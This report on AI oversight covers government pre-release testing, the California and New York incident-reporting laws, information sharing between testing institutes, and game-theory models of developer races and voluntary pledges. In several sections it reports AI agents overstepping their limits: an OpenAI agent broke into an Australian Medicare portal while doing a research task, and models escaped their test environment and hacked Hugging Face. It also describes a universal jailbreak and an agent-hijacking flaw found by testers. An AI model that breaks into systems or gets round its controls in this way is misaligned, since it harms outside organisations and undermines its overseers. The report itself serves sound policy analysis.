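Overseers can more easily notice that a developer has withheld information if the developer had promised to publish it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This was an accusation by a private group, not a legal finding. The group could tell that the documents were missing only because OpenAI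 had committed to publishing them.

A developer that must disclose every test it runs may decide to run fewer, so an overseer probably needs some say over what the developer tests as well as what it discloses.

### Testing before release

An overseer can avoid part of this problem by running its own tests on a model. Two public bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this with the leading American developers.

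In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer. The agreements are voluntary, as are developers' arrangements with the British institute.

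The two institutes' tests have changed products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the system but found these flaws in the released product.

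Anthropic reported in the same month that the two institutes had found several ways around its safeguards. One was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. Both companies had given the testers more access than ordinary customers get, including versions of their models with safeguards removed.

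These are good results, but both accounts come from the companies, which described flaws they had already dealt with. A developer that ignored a serious finding would have little reason to publish it. The public record of testing is itself selective, so it can't show how often a warning makes no difference.

Neither institute can order a developer to delay a release, so each depends on persuasion, which takes time. Suppose a developer gives testers a model ten days before an announced launch date. If they find a serious flaw on the ninth day, the developer has to choose between an embarrassing delay and a hurried repair. If the testers had two months' access, the developer could act on the same finding much more easily.

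In 2026 the Trump administration expanded voluntary testing but said little about its terms. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that by June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for government review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them. In early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, officials finalised a set of tests of hacking ability. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who announced the tests gave no immediate details of what they would measure or how the government would report the results.

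CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published this framework as of 10 September. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them. But the government could publish which abilities it tests for, how long the testers get and who receives the results without revealing the questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were when a developer boasts of government testing.

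The British institute's access depended partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows developers to cooperate with Britain but doesn't require them to. A voluntary agreement between a company and a foreign institute is fragile if a third party can interrupt it by asking.

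### Legal duties to report

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that replace some of the developers' discretion with legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A US federal duty to report safety test results lapsed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. The European Union has its own law and Code of Practice.

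California's SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The approach has spread beyond California, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois.

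The laws in California and New York both apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and Brookings describe California's reporting deadlines. New York's deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

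| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
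| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Large developers send summaries of their assessments, normally every three months | The same |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's deadline is five times as short, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The RAISE Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's list is nearly identical:

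- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
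- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 require someone to have suffered harm already. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the state said the event fell below the law's reporting threshold. This seems like a serious gap, because an escape that hurts nobody gives regulators a chance to learn before a worse one happens, and the law lets the developer keep it to itself. OpenAI apparently saw the problem too. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to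 strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

If the threshold were so low that developers had to report every odd thing an agent did, the office could receive thousands of reports and miss the important one. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the design choices that California has to make early. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. California might do both by requiring quick reports whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed, and a periodic summary of lesser faults.

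The regular summaries about internal use may be more valuable than the incident reports. They cover models that the public has never seen, and because each has a due date, the office will notice if one is missing. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might tempt a company to assess less. The RAISE Act partly closes this loophole by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it.

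Both laws also forbid false statements about catastrophic risk, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists this ban among the California law's main duties. New York's ban covers only materially false or misleading statements and exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. Such bans help make disclosure truthful, which the models of racing developers mostly assume it already is. But silence is usually not a false statement, so the bans do little against selective disclosure unless the law also specifies what a company must report.

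The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue for a "large" developer. A company that expected a report to delay a profitable release or prompt a lawsuit might accept the fine, although a public case by a state attorney general would also damage its reputation. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so don't apply to them.

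Few people will see the reports. The California bill exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the bill text on the law firm Sidley's site, and New York has a similar exemption. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the state's office can choose to pass reports to other government bodies, and from 2028 it must publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year. States could share more, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

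Confidentiality probably makes the reports more candid. But a group like the Midas Project can't check confidential reports, so the public has to rely on the state to notice what is missing.

### What testing institutes should share with each other

Unlike most countries, Britain and the United States have direct access to leading developers. The British and American testing institutes have belonged since 2024 to an international network whose members agreed to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". There is disagreement over how much they should share.

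Thurnherr proposes deciding with two questions. Does the information contain a company's secrets? And if it leaked, could it help someone build a more capable model or do harm? If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. A clear yes to either is a reason to keep it from the network, at least for now. When the answers are uncertain, each institute has to judge the case. Applied to particular kinds of information, this gives roughly the following result:

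| Suggested treatment | Information | Main gain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Common standards and less repeated work | Little |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results after release | More institutes can test models and agree on the risks | Leaked methods could help people bring out dangerous abilities, and developers may object |
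| Keep from the network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other trade secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | The earliest warning | Theft, a lost technical lead and a breakdown in relations with developers |

The first row is fairly easy to accept. Smaller institutes gain skills, and developers face fewer conflicting demands.

The dispute is mainly about whether to share pre-release test results. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to exchange early signs of dangerous abilities across borders, because a model built in one country can cause harm in another. Thurnherr would generally keep these results out of the network, because a leak could help foreign competitors and make developers less willing to cooperate.

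A bigger network makes leaks more likely even if every member is careful. If ten institutes each have an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

The two positions overlap. Pistillo and Stix would share information only with institutes that can protect it, using existing arrangements for exchanging classified material. Thurnherr accepts that an institute might share sensitive results with one trusted ally. Both positions would probably let Britain and the United States compare results on an unreleased model, but neither would allow the full results to go to an institute with weak security.

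What the recipient could do with the information should also count. Suppose an institute in Japan learned two weeks early that a new model was very good at finding flaws in banking software. It could tell banks to install their updates and watch for attacks. To do this, it would need to know roughly what the model can do, but not how the testers got it to do it. Sharing the level of an ability but not the method would preserve most of the benefit, though the level is still commercially sensitive. Thurnherr also recommends splitting the categories more finely, which would help identify cases like this.

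Damaging relations with developers is a serious concern mostly because the institutes depend on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr notes that a cooperative relationship may matter less if the institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information. An institute with a right of inspection could risk annoying a developer, although it would still have to worry about leaks.

### The Medicare breach

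On 19 June 2026, while researching medical spending at someone's request, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it reached both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

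Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to report a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for security tips from the public.

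Agency staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

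About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the news reached the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the report upwards. Each delay needs a different remedy. OpenAI could have found the breach sooner by monitoring its agents more closely. A legal deadline for reporting would have affected only the second delay, because it is counted from the day the developer discovers the incident. And if Australia had given developers a staffed contact point for AI incidents, the email reporting the breach would probably not have sat in a general inbox.

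The new state laws might not have prevented even the second delay. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. But the breach probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under the California or New York law, because nobody died or was injured and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. If it had counted, the report would have gone to an office in Sacramento or New York, which could have decided whether to tell anyone else.

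The Australian government couldn't draw any conclusion from OpenAI's silence over the summer, because it had no reason to suspect that there was anything to disclose. This is a more extreme version of the example with the one-in-ten chance of a test. Requiring developers to report every month how many outside systems their agents had entered without permission, even if the number was zero, could change that. A missing report would then be a warning, and a regulator could punish a developer that knowingly reported a false zero. But developers would still have to look for such entries. In July 2026, OpenAI might have honestly reported zero because it didn't know of any.

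Australia has since set up a task force, carried out a rapid review and moved towards a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The most important disclosure of 2026 went much better, by the companies' own account. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms.

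The companies could withhold this much because people can defend themselves without knowing how the attack works. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods based on different mathematics. A bank needs to know that it should move to those standards soon, but it doesn't need the proof. Publishing the methods would have given attackers the most dangerous kind of capability finding. In the Medicare case, by contrast, Services Australia needed specifics because it had to find and close a particular hole in one server.

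The recipient, the National Security Agency (NSA), was also much better prepared than Services Australia, where the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The NSA has its own cryptographers, who can judge such a claim, and the authority to advise on protecting sensitive networks. On 2 December it called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

But the companies' incentives may explain as much as the procedure. Reporting the mathematical weaknesses made the companies look capable and responsible, and they had no mistake to admit because the weaknesses had always existed. In the Medicare email, OpenAI had to admit that its own agent had broken into a government system. Voluntary disclosure probably works better for discoveries than for accidents, and these two cases fit that pattern but are too few to establish it.

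The similarity of the two companies' discoveries may also have helped. Once one had reported, the government would have known what to ask the other, and the second company's silence would have looked suspicious. This is a guess, because the companies have not revealed who reported first. An overseer that hears from several developers can use each one's disclosures to work out what the others might be withholding.

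Telling the public went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a separate finding, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose.

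Secrecy caused some of this confusion, because people who hear that a danger exists but not which systems it affects will guess, and some will guess badly. The companies and the government coordinated their messages on 5 December. They might have avoided some of the panic by doing so before the first warning.

The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether that meant two days or two months. For the Medicare breach, an Australian senator asked for the documents, and anyone can now work out how many days passed before it was reported.

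## When commitments hold and when they fail

A developer that promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test may later find that the delay would lose it its biggest customer to a rival. Whether it keeps its promise depends mainly on four things: whether it would want to hold the model back anyway, whether anyone would notice if it released the model, what consequences it would face for breaking the promise, and whether its rivals have promised the same.

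A penalty deters a breach only if someone is likely to notice. Suppose breaking a promise is worth $50 million to the developer, and there is a one in five chance that anyone finds out. The penalty then has to exceed $250 million to make the breach unprofitable. If an outside monitor raises the chance to four in five, about $63 million is enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be much too small in both cases, though lawsuits and lost customers might make up the difference.

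A company's promise of restraint is easier to keep when a rival makes the same promise, because impatient customers can't switch to a faster competitor. Breaking the promise also carries a penalty, because the rival can drop its own restraint in response. In 2025 OpenAI wrote a condition like this into its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

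### Three developers in a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that would all be safer if they slowed down together. Each devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that spends half its computing power on capability research gets through it in 18 months. During this period, any of the three could cause a catastrophe that destroys them all. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to catch up, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous systems. With Gan's main numbers, the extra safety knowledge matters more than the added exposure.

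Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazards over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a total of 1.39 means a 75% risk. The central idea is a "hurdle", the cut in this total needed to make one more month of delay acceptable.

A common rule delays all three developers by a month, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is waiting another month for profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. To be worthwhile, the delay therefore has to lower the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

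A racing developer that slows down alone loses more and gains less:

- It loses the same 0.25% from waiting for its profits.
- It loses about 2.5% more because its rivals become likelier to win the prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's value in the model.
- It removes only its own third of the hazard, and its rivals share the benefit.

By slowing down alone, the developer gives up 2.75% but gets only a third of the safety that a joint delay would bring. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the joint benefit is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this threshold, ignoring the benefit to rivals accounts for 0.5, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

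Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A racing developer will wait another month only if the same delay by everyone would lower the risk to about 73%. Under a common rule, the developers would accept a month's delay even if it lowered the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The results for different arrangements are as follows:

| Who slows down | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
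|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer, to the coordinated pace | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for the others | 69 months for that developer, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| Everyone, under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Everyone, under a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one developer slows down alone, it achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, even though its rivals slow down somewhat in response. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might speed up instead. A pledge by all three to adopt the coordinated pace would not last without enforcement, because each developer would gain by breaking it. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, and a developer acting in its own interest would need it to be worth at least 8.3%.

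The 6% figure depends on a drastic rule that would limit capability research to less than a thousandth of each developer's computing power and extend the takeoff period to almost six years. A rule that delayed everyone by a year would leave the risk at 47%, only ten points lower than if one developer nearly stopped by itself.

#### What the numbers rest on

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as illustrations from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. The 8.3% therefore shows how attractive the prize would have to be for developers to race this fast despite so much danger, not how reckless real developers are.

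Gan repeats the exercise with a risk of 25% for racing developers. Their hurdle falls to 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. That reduction of 21 percentage points is still large, but smaller than the 69 points in the first case.

The contest also matters less in this version. If Gan removes the contest while developers still ignore the harm to their rivals, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks by 91% in the 75% case and by 69% in the 25% case. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, removing the contest then closes 39% of the gap in the 75% case and 20% in the 25% case. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. So if the danger is moderate, making developers bear more of the harm they cause might narrow the gap more than making the prize less attractive.

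Some of the model's other assumptions are restrictive. It assumes that developers don't adjust their safety research, earn nothing during the race that affects their choices, and ignore harm to the public. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The model can't produce the race it assumes if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%, because developers would then not choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest.

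#### Publishing everything

Gan finds that the race would also end if every developer published all its capability findings at once. All three would then work from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models, and that developer would bear the full danger of the advance along with the rest. Each would therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, and there would be no promise to enforce.

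Gan's result can be reconciled with the finding that helping a weaker competitor can make a race more dangerous. Such help usually narrows a lead without eliminating it, and close rivals have the strongest reason to cut corners. Gan's result requires developers to publish all their research immediately. If they publish late or keep some of it private, a small lead becomes valuable again, and partial openness could leave them closer together and still racing. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the published findings.

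### When restraint enforces itself

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and never react to each other, so they can't promise to stop if others do and threaten to start again if others cheat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can do this. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Pauses are reversible, unlike in their *Racing to Ruin*.

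In this model, safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no risk as long as neither company's technology gets ahead of it. If either does, there is some chance each month of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing the technology only as fast as safety research advances.

Suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 4% a month to a company's profit growth, and that a rival's racing subtracts 2%. If both race, each gains 2% a month compared with pacing together. Suppose also that the companies start level with each other and with safety, and that the monthly chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety they get. The outcome then depends on that chance:

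- Below 2% a month, both companies are better off racing even after counting the danger, and they won't pace together for long.
- Between 2% and 4%, both would prefer to pace together, but a company that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too. Joint pacing and racing are both stable.
- Above 4%, pacing is stable but an unconditional race isn't. Even a company whose rival never slows down gains by pacing for a while.

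In the middle range, an agreement can hold without a court or regulator to enforce it. Each company paces as long as the other does, and both race permanently after any breach. The threat to race is believable because racing is each company's best response to a rival that races. For the same reason, it is hard for either company to slow down first. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its value compared with racing throughout, but that is enough to deter it.

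The agreement also depends on how quickly a breach is detected. A company that speeds up in secret builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and responds. In the example above, suppose that the safe pace is half of top speed and that the companies discount future profits at 5% a month. By the paper's formula, pacing can then hold with a detection delay of up to about 9 months if the danger is 2.5% a month, and up to about 20 months if it is 3%. Above 4%, pacing can hold however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

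Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. But if they are already too far ahead of safety, they lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that they prefer to race.

The model also assumes that both companies know how dangerous the technology is and agree on it. Real developers disagree widely. If one company estimates the danger at 3% a month and the other at 1%, the second will prefer to race no matter what the first threatens. Evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as a better way of detecting violations.

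Joint restraint is probably less fragile than in Gan's model, since real companies watch each other and can respond within months. But it is probably harder than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has only two companies. With five developers, one that doubts the danger can restart the race for the other four.

### Trading knowledge for a promise not to race

Equal promises are less attractive when one side is well ahead. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain in which the side that is behind promises not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

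The leader could offer money instead, but a promise of regular payments can break down. While the laggard stands still, the leader's advantage grows until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that sees this coming will refuse the deal at the start. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

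Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When there is a lot to gain from finishing first, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, because a laggard just behind would rather try to win, and a leader very far ahead doesn't need the laggard's promise to stay out of the race. The deal can sometimes survive even when one side can't fully observe whether the other is complying.

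The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there could soon be many more nuclear powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

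Sharing civilian nuclear technology has sometimes helped countries develop the weapons it was supposed to prevent. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This danger could be greater with AI because the same model may be able to design medicines and attack computer networks, whereas a power station and a bomb are different objects.

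### Letting companies choose whether to promise

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022) argue for voluntary pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They model a large population of developers that compete in races and gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe development is faster but may cause a setback that wipes out the developer's own gains.

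Before a race, developers can agree to develop safely. Either the other developer or an institution then penalizes any developer that made the agreement and broke it. Developers that never agreed face no penalty.

When the risk is low, fast development may be better for society. A general ban would then hold back useful work by punishing everyone who takes a risk, whereas pledges with penalties don't stop fast developers. When the risk is higher, safe development would be better for everyone, but faster developers tend to displace safer ones, and the pledges help the safer ones survive. Han and colleagues found that these pledges produced good outcomes for society across the short races they studied.

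Their result doesn't support pledges without penalties, because penalties keep developers from signing and then cheating. Letting companies opt out is also fairly harmless in their model, since a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys everyone, including those who kept their promises, so a single reckless developer outside the agreement matters much more.

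### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry tried a large voluntary programme without meaningful penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. A few years later, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on issues like pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years they did not need outside certification that they were doing so.

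In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the results by following about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took data on each plant's toxic emissions from a federal register, weighted the emissions by each substance's toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

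Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Once it was running, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

Members and non-members differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried to correct for these differences in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

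*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found nearly the opposite for accidents. It estimates that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, the programme worked only where keeping the promise was in the company's interest.

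Voluntary AI pledges might follow the same pattern. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of a model that cost billions of dollars to build, but much less reason to spend three months checking for a danger that would mainly affect the public.

### The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, protect model weights from theft, report publicly on what their models could do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

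Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each promise into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

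The scores measure what outsiders could confirm, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its model. Companies want to protect such valuable property, but they also have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The difficulty of confirming compliance is itself a weakness of the pledge, because a company that quietly kept it would get the same score as one that ignored it.

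A high score does not guarantee safety either. The top-scoring company's models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal in 2026. The 2023 commitments covered testing and disclosure, and a company can do a fair amount of both while running dangerous experiments.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

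*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) found that the frameworks gave this strongly worded commitment little substance. The paper scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified what capability would make them pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

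A promise to publish a document by a certain date is easy to check, and most leading developers published one, though some were late. Nobody can check a promise to stop at an intolerable risk if the company hasn't said how much risk is intolerable, so the company could go past any sensible limit and still honestly say it had kept its word.

New York's RAISE Act lets the state fine large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, a promise that began as voluntary. But it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate. The law would work better if it also required definite limits.

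### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent voluntary pledge so far came on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

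1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
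4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which some lawyers think could raise antitrust problems. The text, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, says nothing about how fast the companies may develop AI. It does say that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

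The original agreement had no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December 2026, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in the article in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety |
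| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The dates make some breaches visible. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and look for its published plan. The January promises are harder to check. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so a low standard would satisfy the wording, and a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can hardly fail. The auditors have no deadline, and the companies have no set obligations if the auditors find a serious problem. The companies also don't have to publish the results. Who chooses and pays the auditors matters a good deal too.

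#### The case for it

Supporters see the accord as a quick first step at a time when Congress can't agree on a law. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, and praised the companies' "self-policing". The vice president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

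David Sacks, a Trump adviser, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagree about what should follow the accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed the accord, stressed that it was only a start. Amodei has called for slower development and doesn't see voluntary audits as a substitute for a law.

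Lawsuits may also help enforce the accord. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims. If an auditor reports a flaw, the board committee ignores it and the flaw later causes harm, the report could become important evidence in court. That risk would give directors a reason to act on bad news, although it might also tempt companies to ask their auditors narrow questions.

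#### The case against it

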